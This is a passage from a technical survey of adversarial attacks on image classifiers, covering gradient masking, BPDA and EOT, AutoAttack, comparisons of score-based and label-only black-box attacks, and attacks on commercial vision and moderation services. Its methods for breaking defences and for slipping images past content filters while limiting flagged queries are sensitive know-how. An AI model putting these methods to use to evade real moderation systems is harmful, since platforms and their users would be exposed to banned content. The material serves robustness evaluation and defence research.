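BIM also maximised the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), while NES and SPSA worked directly on the margin. The choice of loss can have a larger effect than the small differences on TRADES and Convex. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD on 43 models with defences. The version of PGD that most often did best left the models with an average accuracy of 54.8% when it used cross-entropy and 50.4% when it used the margin.

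On the JPEG model, BIM also had to use an approximate gradient, because the compression leaves no usable one. NATTACK needs no gradient and relies on the model's actual response to each change. Its median perturbation was below 0.0005, compared with 0.002 on the same network without compression, so JPEG compression made the model easier for NATTACK to fool. This is possibly because a tiny change can push a value over a rounding threshold, and rounding then makes the change larger.

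ADP is deterministic and differentiable, so BIM had its exact gradient. NES had only a rough estimate of the gradient but reduced accuracy to almost the same level, 12.1%. This suggests that the loss or the number of steps limited BIM, though Dong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Gradient masking

Some models have gradients that are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. The three-coordinate classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, shows how easily it can happen. At the original input, f is 0.7 and the correct class has a probability of 0.668. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

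−(1 − 0.668) · (3, −2, 1) ≈ (−1.0, 0.66, −0.33),

which has the right signs for an attack.

Multiplying f by 1,000 changes no labels and no adversarial examples, but it raises the margin to 700. At that margin, 32-bit arithmetic stores the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. The factor 1 − p becomes zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. FGSM and BIM therefore leave the input unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust.

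A score-based attacker who sees f can still measure its slopes and fool the model. This beats a white-box attack that uses the gradient of the loss, but a white-box attacker can remove that advantage by using the gradient of f instead, which is (3000, −2000, 1000) and has the same signs as before. The masking can also stop some score-based attacks, because an attacker who receives only the probabilities sees 1 and 0 everywhere except very close to the boundary.

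Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all entries of the defended model's gradient were zero, and PGD with cross-entropy loss was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design leads to masking. They found three ways in which this happens:

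- Rounding and other non-differentiable operations leave the gradient missing or wrong.
- Randomness in the model or its input makes the gradient different each time.
- A very long calculation makes the gradient vanish or explode on the way back to the input.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on one of these effects. With attacks designed around each defence, they broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

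One of the defences replaces each colour value with a "thermometer" code. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes leave the code unchanged, so the attacker gets no gradient. The defence's designers combined the code with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack must have been weak, because attackers with less access did better.

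Athalye and colleagues then improved the white-box attack with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real thermometer code on the forward pass but replaces its sudden jumps with gradual slopes on the backward pass. This reduced the model's accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the thermometer code. For JPEG compression, BPDA can treat the image as unchanged on the backward pass, because compression alters it only slightly. The approximation makes each attack step less precise, so the attack often needs more steps. BIM's 20 steps may therefore have been too few for Dong and colleagues' JPEG model.

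PixelDefend, another of the seven, allows a rare comparison between a score-based attack and an adapted white-box one. It uses a generative model to move each image towards ones that resemble the model's training data, and the gradient vanishes in that long calculation. At a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 10% with the score-based attack SPSA, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% with the white-box attack BPDA. Both attacks removed nearly all of the apparent protection. The one-point difference means little because the two groups used different implementations of the defence.

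Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the error rate that a perfect attack would cause minus the error rate that this attack causes. Nobody can calculate the perfect attack's error rate for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower limit on it. For a JPEG-compressing ImageNet classifier, a transfer attack left 15% accuracy and SPSA left 0%, so the model's obscurity to the transfer attack was 15 points.

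### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each contradicts something that must be true of a good attack. For example, an attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget can replace the image with one from another class, so any failure is a fault in the attack.

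*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls it "strong evidence for gradient masking" when a gradient-free attack outperforms a white-box attack. It advises evaluators to compare the attacks on individual images as well as on average, since an attack that is stronger overall can still fail on some images where a weaker one succeeds. They should then find out why the white-box attack failed on the images where only the gradient-free attack succeeded.

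A black-box attack can also win because the white-box attack took too few steps, even when the model doesn't mask its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) predicts that both single-step and iterative gradient attacks will beat SPSA if a model's gradients are sound. The undefended Res-56 fails that test, because SPSA leaves 0.0% accuracy and FGSM leaves 21.6%. But BIM, an iterative gradient attack, also reaches zero, so the model's gradients are clearly useful and single-step FGSM is simply a weak attack.

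If the white-box attack outperforms the black-box attacks in a test, that result proves even less, because all of the attacks may have been weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating the absence of the five signs of gradient obfuscation as proof that a defence is sound, especially when the defence adds random noise.

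*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient attacks on its own defended malware detector. Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries, and a label-only attack succeeded less often. The expected order held outside image classification, and the paper takes this as evidence against gradient masking. But the defence also reduces the precision of its inputs, and Athalye and colleagues adapted the gradient to break image defences that did the same. The order of the results does not rule out a similar attack on this detector.

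### Square Attack against PGD

Square Attack, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, doesn't estimate gradients, so it often succeeds on models where PGD fails. They tested it on MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, but measured the perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. PGD was already known to perform badly in this case because of gradient masking. Each score-based attack had 10,000 queries per image, and PGD could restart from new random points. The table shows the models' robust accuracy under each attack.

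| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 | ℓ2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Bandit attack | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

At a budget of 2.5, a single run of Square Attack left 2.4% accuracy, while PGD left 36.0% after 100 starts. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. Yet most of the other score-based attacks also did badly at the smallest budget. SignHunter hardly worked because its ℓ2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, so it can't concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels. An evaluator who had tried only SignHunter would have seen no sign of gradient masking.

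More computation can sometimes make a white-box attack succeed against a model that masks its gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two defences that encourage a network to produce small or similar logits. Against clean logit pairing on MNIST, PGD left 62.4% accuracy after one start and 4.1% after 10,000, while Square Attack left 6.1% in a single run of up to 20,000 queries. Against logit squeezing, accuracy under PGD fell from 70.6% to 5.0% with the extra starts, and Square Attack left 2.6%. Random restarts help because some starting points have a useful gradient, but 10,000 restarts per image are too slow for routine testing.

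Square Attack also did well on MNIST models under the ℓ∞ norm they had been trained for. With ε = 0.3, it reduced the accuracy of the model of Mądry and colleagues to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result then known, 88.13%. It reduced the accuracy of the MNIST version of TRADES to 92.58%, below the previous record of 93.33%. These results took up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of 20,000. An evaluator can run that many on their own computer, but few attackers could send so many to a paid service.

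### Random predictions

Randomness hinders score-based attacks more than white-box ones, the opposite of the effect of rounding in JPEG and thermometer coding. RSE's accuracy is 23.5% under BIM, 48.6% under NATTACK, 78.7% under SPSA and 79.7% under NES. Without an attack it is 86.1%, so NES fools the model on only about 7% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Dong and colleagues attribute the weakness of the score-based attacks to the model's random predictions, which make the estimated gradients useless.

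With the settings used, NES and SPSA moved each coordinate by only about 0.001 per query. The effect of such a small change is hard to distinguish from the noise, as with the randomly scaled logits described earlier.

The white-box attacker can hold one draw of the noise fixed and use backpropagation to get the exact gradient for it, so they don't have to compare noisy scores. The gradient differs somewhat between draws, so they average over several. A black-box attacker cannot hold the noise fixed, because the service draws it afresh for every query. NATTACK is probably less affected by the noise than NES and SPSA because it spreads its samples more widely, which makes the differences between scores larger than the noise.

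Randomness even changes which black-box attacks are more effective. RSE keeps 60.0% accuracy under transferred BIM, nearly 20 points less than under NES with 20,000 queries. A transfer attack gets no feedback from the target, so noise in the target's answers doesn't affect how the attack builds its adversarial examples. On ImageNet, too, Dong and colleagues found that two randomised defences usually kept higher accuracy than the other models against score-based attacks.

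These defences offer much less protection against white-box attackers who average the gradient over many random draws. One of them, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads each image. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step and averaged the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model made an error in all ten random trials. Uesato and colleagues used the same idea with a smaller budget of 2/255 and reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1%.

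EOT doesn't always need much computation. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to average ten gradients at each step, corrected a numerical fault that made the gradient explode, and reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Random defences therefore show why the order of white-box and black-box results is a poor test of a model. On RSE, the white-box attack beats the score-based attacks by a wide margin, but part of that margin comes from the score-based attacks failing, and it doesn't show whether a better white-box attack exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests fixing the randomness at one value as another check. If the attack still fails, something else is wrong with it.

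### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, researchers had broken so many published defences that a new one's reported accuracy was hard to trust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that works without manual tuning. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size.
- APGD with a second loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), tries nine target classes in turn.
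- FAB is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation and also tries nine target classes.
- Square Attack makes one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four.

APGD addresses the problem of a fixed step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check have increased the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the previous check.

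The DLR loss addresses the problem that arose when the logits were multiplied by 1,000. For a correctly classified image, it is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same. Over the 43 models, the average accuracy fell from 54.8% with the best standard version of PGD and cross-entropy to 48.5% with APGD and DLR. Both attacks have full access to the model, so the difference of more than six points comes entirely from the algorithm.

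Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack because the other three attacks in it all depend on gradients and can fail for the same reason. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack beat the white-box attacks in AutoAttack's tests on all nine MNIST models.

Square Attack adds little to gradient attacks on models whose gradients are reliable. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that its adversarially trained networks had about the same accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, as under a single gradient attack, GAMA. Square Attack is still useful in case a model's gradients are masked, which an evaluator cannot rule out in advance.

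Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Most of those papers had relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, so their results overstated the strength of the defences because the attacks were too weak.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covers more than 120 defences. For each one, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It lists both because even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and an attack designed for a particular model may reduce accuracy further.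 The 2022 paper introduces an automatic search for stronger combinations of attacks.

Such rankings compare models against an attacker with full access, so they are a poor guide to how well each model would resist an attacker limited to a few thousand queries. RSE loses more than 60 points of accuracy to BIM and about six to NES, while PGD-AT loses 39 to BIM and 22 to NES. A defender who cared only about NES would prefer RSE, but one who expected the parameters to leak would choose PGD-AT.

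### Models without a useful gradient

Some models offer no useful gradient even without a defence. The output of a decision tree, for example, changes only in jumps. Access to the parameters still helps, because an attacker who can see that the tree changes its answer at x₁ = 0.4 knows exactly how far to move x₁, while a black-box attacker has to search for the threshold. Text models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker can replace a token but cannot change it by a small amount. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* identifies this discrete input as a major difference from images and sound. A neural text classifier converts each token into a list of numbers and does have a gradient with respect to those numbers, but the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and the numbers for another token can be very different. A score query measures the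 effect of the actual replacement. The white-box attacker can make the same measurement on their own copy and use the gradient as a rough guide to which replacements to try first.

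## Experiments with score-based and label-only attacks

Score-based and label-only attacks are hard to compare because they usually start on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A score-based attacker has no misclassified input until the attack succeeds, while a label-only attacker has one throughout, though its perturbation is usually far over the budget.

The three-coordinate classifier shows how this can distort a comparison. With a budget of 0.2 per coordinate, a score-based attacker needs four queries to learn the weights and can then submit an adversarial example. The label-only attacker in the 14-query example causes an error after one query, but after 11 queries its change to the input is still 0.35, which exceeds the budget. If an experimenter stops both attacks after 11 queries and counts errors of any size, they look equally good, even though only the score-based attacker has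 succeeded within the budget.

### Measuring both kinds of attack in the same way

A fair comparison measures the share of images on which each attack has found an error within distance ε of the original after a given number of queries, using the same model, images, norm and goal. For a label-only attack, the experimenter tracks the distance to the original throughout the run and records when that distance first falls to ε, so a single run gives a result for every ε. Square Attack and similar score-based methods fix ε in advance, so they need a new run for each ε.

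Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 13 label-only and 16 score-based attacks under the same limits. On ImageNet, they allowed changes of up to 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm (just under 8/255) or 3 in the ℓ2 norm. Untargeted attacks could use 10,000 queries. Targeted attacks could use 100,000, because most would not have produced any adversarial examples with the smaller budget. For each image, the target was the class the model ranked in the middle.

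Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. To check that this was enough, they drew five such sets at random and found the overall results hardly changed. Results for individual images varied a great deal, and some images resisted every attack of both kinds. They attribute this to distance from the decision boundary, since the resistant images they examined lay far from it.

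The average number of queries in these experiments covers only successful attacks, which favours an attack that succeeds on a few easy images and fails on the rest. Suppose one attack fools the model on 900 of 1,000 images with an average of 1,000 queries, and another on 300 with an average of 400. The second has the lower average, but if each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, its average rises to 7,120, compared with 1,900 for the first.

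Zheng and colleagues plotted success rate against the number of queries for score-based attacks, but for label-only attacks they plotted the mean squared error between the altered image and the original. They argue that a fixed perturbation budget does not apply to attacks that start from a misclassified image, although they applied one in their main comparison. Mean squared error is a poor measure for ℓ∞ attacks. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an error of about 0.00098, while changing one value in a hundred by 50/255 gives about 0.00038, even though the second change is more than six times larger in the ℓ∞ norm.

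Untargeted attacks on undefended models often succeed almost every time, which can also hide differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend testing with targeted attacks and adversarially trained models, where performance can vary more. They also recommend reporting local computing time, because the ranking of query attacks can change when time is limited instead of queries.

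### The best attacks in the benchmark

CISA (customized iteration and sampling attack) was the best label-only attack on ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet network. It had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four combinations of attack goal and norm. MCG (meta conditional generator) was the best score-based attack, followed closely by PRGF, which mixes a surrogate's gradient with random directions.

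CISA and MCG both rely on surrogate models. CISA starts with an altered image from a transfer attack on a surrogate. It then uses label queries to shrink the change, choosing its samples according to how sensitive the image is to noise and adapting its step lengths to earlier query results. MCG trains a network that generates perturbations and adjusts it to each new attack. It also uses the target's past outputs to make the surrogate behave more like the target, then continues with an existing query attack.

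Both top attacks use this outside help, so comparing them is fairer than comparing CISA with Square Attack. Among the attacks that use random search and no surrogate, RayS was the best label-only attack and Square Attack was the best score-based attack. SignHunter was the best of the score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues classify as gradient estimation.

Random search also did better than gradient estimation in untargeted label-only ℓ∞ attacks. The attacks fell into two distinct groups by number of queries per image, and the random-search attacks were in the group that needed fewer. Suya and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider literature, where attacks that estimate gradients are better at finding the smallest change, while attacks that don't estimate them tend to do better when the budget is fixed, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

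The poor results of OPT and Sign-OPT, whose perturbations remained large even after many queries, fit this pattern. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, including some designed for only one of these norms. This test used ℓ∞, which suits RayS because it searches only directions that change every coordinate equally, the natural shape for an ℓ∞ perturbation. Ray search with Gaussian directions lacks this advantage, so its results here are weak evidence of how it would perform under ℓ2.

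For score-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget. At 1/255, the best attacks succeeded on only 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and all the others on 100%. Comparing score-based and label-only attacks at the larger budget would reveal little, because almost any score-based attack would reach 100%.

For most score-based and label-only attacks, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, as measured by the average number of queries divided by the success rate. Zheng and colleagues drew the networks' decision boundaries and found them simpler and less fragmented in the models that were harder to fool. Each drawing shows only a flat slice through three images in a space with 150,528 dimensions, so the drawings suggest but do not establish that simpler boundaries make a model harder to fool.

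### What a label-only attacker can do with a given number of queries

HopSkipJump shows why label-only attacks do badly with few queries. Each step requires binary search and a batch of probes that grows as the attack proceeds, so on a 224×224 image it can take about five steps in 1,000 queries, 26 in 10,000 and 127 in 100,000. Ten times as many queries allow only about five times as many steps, although the later steps use better estimates.

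Sign-OPT has a similar overhead. With 200 labels per round, plus those needed for its distance searches, it can complete fewer than five rounds in 1,000 queries and fewer than 50 in 10,000. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also identify exact boundary searches as a major source of queries in label-only attacks.

A score-based attack that uses random search, such as Square Attack, can benefit from every query. Suya and colleagues report that full-score attacks without any surrogate or extra data can find many untargeted adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries. The label-only attack HopSkipJump would still be collecting its first batch of probes after that many queries.

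Score-based attacks also do much better than label-only attacks at 10,000 queries. Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best label-only attack at that limit, and near-perfect success with full scores. But in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, 10,000 queries would have been too few for most targeted attacks, whether they used scores or labels. The near-perfect result therefore applies to the strongest score-based methods in a particular test, and an average score-based attack may do much worse.

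These gaps are far larger than the factor of 1.57 calculated earlier for one-bit answers, because that figure doesn't account for the label-only attacker having to move toward the original image.

### When an extra score did not help

In the top-k experiment mentioned earlier, Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries against a service that returned only the top class and its confidence. They compared their adapted Square Attack with the earlier NES-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues and with SignFlip, a label-only attack.

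As the number of queries grew, the adapted Square Attack clearly beat the NES attack. But SignFlip, which doesn't use the model's confidence, beat the Square Attack for most of the range of query counts.

The top class's score helps so little partly because it leaves out the scores of the other classes. At the original image, the service reports only the confidence of the original class. If that falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the attacker can't tell whether the target class or some other class has gained. The attacker sees the target's score only while the target is the top class. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues therefore starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original image while trying to keep the target on top. Suya and colleagues' version of Square Attack uses the same design. Both attacks therefore lose the main advantage of full scores, which is being able to start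 at the original image.

Even when the target is the top class, its confidence does not determine its margin over the runner-up. Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.40 and the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.60. If the runner-up has 0.39, the image is almost on the decision boundary, but if no other class has more than 0.01, the target leads by at least 0.39. An attack that tries to raise the target's confidence may therefore use queries on an image that was in no danger of losing the target label.

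In each round, SignFlip reduces the largest change to any coordinate and reverses the signs of a random selection of the changes. It then queries the model with the new image and accepts it only if the model still returns the target class, so the attacker never has to estimate how far the target class leads the others.

An attacker with top-1 access can always ignore the confidence, so the result reflects the algorithms and not the level of access. An experimenter who compared only the NES attack with the adapted Square Attack would have underestimated what this attacker can do. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend including attacks designed for more restricted access as baselines.

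A better algorithm might combine the two, for example by using the confidence to choose between several changes that all keep the target label. Suya and colleagues think adding the confidence to a label-only attack could help, but their preliminary experiments suggest that this isn't straightforward. When discussing the label-only success rate of 20% at 10,000 queries, they also give a rate of over 30% for their adapted Square Attack. If both figures are for 10,000 queries, the confidence did help at that limit, and SignFlip was ahead at other query counts.

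### How surrogates change the comparison

A surrogate model can save more queries than switching from labels to scores. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues gave score-based attackers four surrogates. ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from the surrogates, had been presented as an improvement on Square Attack, which used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues tried a simpler approach, Hybrid-Square, which first runs a transfer attack and then uses Square Attack only on the images where the transfer fails.

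| Attack | Use of surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | starting images | 100% | 117 |

Most of the saving probably comes from images that need no search. If one image in twenty failed to transfer and then took the usual 2,317 queries, the average over all images would be about 116. The images that fail are likely to be harder than usual, so the actual share may be smaller than one in twenty.

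Scores have no advantage over labels for images that transfer, because either attacker submits the altered image once and learns from the label whether it worked. A label-only version of the same strategy would therefore save as many queries on those images, and the two attackers would differ only on the rest. With good surrogates, the overall gap between them can become small even if labels remain much less useful than scores during a search.

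Surrogates can also help during the search, as in the method of Ma and colleagues. By their formula, a batch of 200 labels on a 224×224 image gives a direction with a cosine of about 0.029 with the true gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.03 is about as accurate, and measuring the slope along it by binary search takes only tens of queries.

A label-only attacker would need about 2,360 perpendicular probes to match a surrogate whose cosine is 0.1, and a score-based attacker would need about 1,510. The same surrogate therefore saves the label-only attacker more queries, which narrows the difference between the two attackers as long as the surrogate is good.

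That condition often fails. One comparison on the BlackboxBench leaderboard uses VGG-19 as the surrogate for several CIFAR-10 networks. A basic iterative attack transferred to a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, in 69% of cases, and to an adversarially trained version of it in 32.5%. Bayesian Attack, a stronger method that attacks many variants of the surrogate, raised the rate to 97% for the ordinary network but only to 33.4% for the adversarially trained one.

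*TransferBench* argues that earlier tests of attacks using several surrogates were too optimistic. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including defended targets and different choices of surrogate. Existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings, and refining the attack by querying the target helped little or not at all. These findings concern transfer attacks with some query feedback, so they don't directly refute the results for CISA or MCG, but they do mean that the lead of those two methods over attacks without surrogates may shrink when the available surrogates are less like the target.

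### Defences that affect scores and labels differently

Zheng and colleagues also ran targeted ℓ∞ attacks on defended ImageNet models, with up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training lowered the success rate without greatly changing the number of queries. Adding random noise to each query made attacks need more queries but lowered their success rate only a little.

Among the label-only attacks, SignFlip and RayS succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defence in the test. QEBA and two other attacks based on HopSkipJump's design reached around 40%. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. HopSkipJump and the attacks based on it depend on binary searches, which random noise can disrupt. But the random-search attacks also did better on adversarially trained models, which always give the same image the same label, so noise can't be the only reason for their lead.

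The 70% figure is surprisingly high for a targeted attack on defended models. On the CIFAR-10 model PGD-AT, white-box BIM reached only about 45%, even with the easier untargeted goal and a slightly larger budget. The datasets differ, and one of the ImageNet models was trained to resist changes of only 1/255, which makes it a much easier target at a budget of 0.03. The results are more useful for ranking the attacks than for estimating how well adversarial training protects models.

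MCG again did best among the score-based attacks, and the defences reduced its success by only 10% to 15% compared with the undefended ResNet-50. The methods used from a few thousand to 30,000 or 40,000 queries.

One defence in the benchmark, AAA (adversarial attack on attackers), works only against attackers who use scores. It alters the logits so that an attacker who follows them moves in the wrong direction. One version changes them with a wave-like function, so that a falling margin can appear to rise. AAA markedly reduced the success of score-based attacks and needs no retraining of the model.

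An attacker can respond to AAA by ignoring the scores and using a label-only attack such as RayS or SignFlip. If AAA leaves the top class unchanged, these attacks receive the same answers as before. AAA therefore can't protect a service better than returning labels alone would, however badly score-based attacks do. A defender who tested AAA only against Square Attack and MCG could easily miss this. AAA may still be worthwhile for a service that has to return some measure of confidence, because it forces the attacker to use a slower method.

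### Whether labels are catching up

Label-only attacks have improved considerably since Boundary Attack. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, their success rates and efficiency rose from the methods of 2017 to those of 2022. CISA with surrogate models reduced the perturbation fastest at low query counts. SignFlip and RayS also reduced it quickly, without surrogates.

Score-based attacks improved over the same period, so the progress in label-only attacks alone doesn't show that the gap between them has closed. Before 2022, most new score-based methods increased either success or efficiency. After that, methods that use surrogates began to improve both. The best attacks of both kinds now rely on surrogates, so any comparison between them depends partly on the choice of surrogate.

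The gap between score-based and label-only attacks depends mainly on the query budget. With about 100 queries and no useful surrogate, score-based attacks can already succeed on many images, while the label-only attack HopSkipJump has barely started its search. The gap is still large at 10,000 queries, where Suya and colleagues give success rates of 20% for label-only attacks and nearly 100% for score-based ones. At 100,000 queries, strong label-only attacks can succeed on most images, even in targeted tests. The gap narrows at large budgets partly because score-based attacks are already near 100% and have little room to improve.

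The recent ray-search methods described earlier, from the groups of Ma, Xu and Liu, can make label-only attacks practical with fewer queries. Their mathematical guarantees don't give the number of queries needed for a given network, because they cover how the search converges but not how far the starting image is from the original.

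## Evidence from deployed services

In the experiments described so far, the researchers ran the target model on their own computers, so only computing time limited the number of queries. A commercial service chooses what to return, may charge for each query, and can monitor what its users submit and suspend their accounts.

### What services return

Most of the commercial services that researchers have studied return more than a bare label but less than a full list of scores. In 2017, Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities gave a confidence score for each name they detected in an image, but none for the hundreds or thousands of other names they could recognise. By 2023, according to Suya and colleagues, Clarifai's models returned scores for at most 200 classes. The 2018 version of Google Cloud Vision returned up to ten labels from an unpublished list of several thousand.

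The scores a service returns aren't always probabilities. For one altered photograph, Google's service gave "dog" 91%, "snow" 84%, "winter" 67% and six other labels between 50% and 87%. The nine scores add up to 634%. The labels don't exclude one another, so the score for "dog" can rise without any other score falling, and an attacker can't calculate a margin from the scores in the usual way.

Other services return a coarser output than a score. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tested a commercial detector of sexual images that rates each image from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 5 ("highly likely"). A small change seldom moves an image to another level, so near the original image the attacker learns little more than they would from a label. The rating may help more farther from the original, since it has four thresholds and a two-class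 label has only one.

Some systems give no direct answer to a query, though the query attacks in the earlier sections all assume a prompt answer every time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and its verdicts are not instant. A spammer may get no usable feedback, or may not know that a model caused the feedback they get.

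### Two demonstrations on commercial classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision in 2018. They took a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski", and tried to make it return "dog". "Dog" was not among the labels returned for that photograph, so they used their top-k method, described earlier, and started from a photograph of a dog. The final image looked like the skiers, but its top label was "dog". No colour value differed from the original by more than 0.1 (about 25 of 255 steps), which was twice the limit in their laboratory experiments. They show one image and do not report how many queries it took.

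A few months earlier, Brendel and colleagues had run Boundary Attack against Clarifai's brand and celebrity models. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers passed only the top name to the attack. They chose images with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to 100×100 pixels, and counted any other name, or no name, as a success. They show five altered images for each model but, again, give no query count.

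The Clarifai models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks such as VGG-19. For a few logos, the attack found changes as small as those for the ImageNet networks, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, but for most images the error was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². If colour values run from 0 to 1, these larger errors correspond to typical changes of 8 to 25 steps out of 255. Some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

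The two demonstrations show that an attacker can fool a commercial model without its parameters or a full list of scores. They are far too small to give a success rate. Even if Brendel and colleagues had drawn their ten images at random and tried no others, an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed on all ten in about one run in twenty. A single attempt would succeed that often if the attack worked just 5% of the time. The demonstrations also can't be used to rank levels of access, because they differed in service, goal and algorithm.

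Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the price of queries. They add that the services attacked did not appear to monitor queries for inappropriate content. An attacker trying to get a banned image past a social network would probably face such monitoring.

### Queries that the service flags

A simple count of queries treats them all as equally costly. On a moderated platform, an image that the filter accepts costs the uploader almost nothing, while one that it flags can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose to measure an attack by

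cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the service classifies as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They measured both counts for label-only attacks on ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they counted a query as flagged if the model put it in the original image's class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median change down to 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞. The approximate figures follow from the ratios they report for their redesigned versions.

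| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | ℓ2 | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | ℓ2 | about 1.1 million | about 610 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 |
| RayS, redesigned | ℓ∞ | about 390 | about 103 |

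The four original ℓ2 attacks rank in the same order when flagged queries are counted, with HopSkipJump best and OPT worst. The redesign moves OPT from last place to ahead of the original HopSkipJump.

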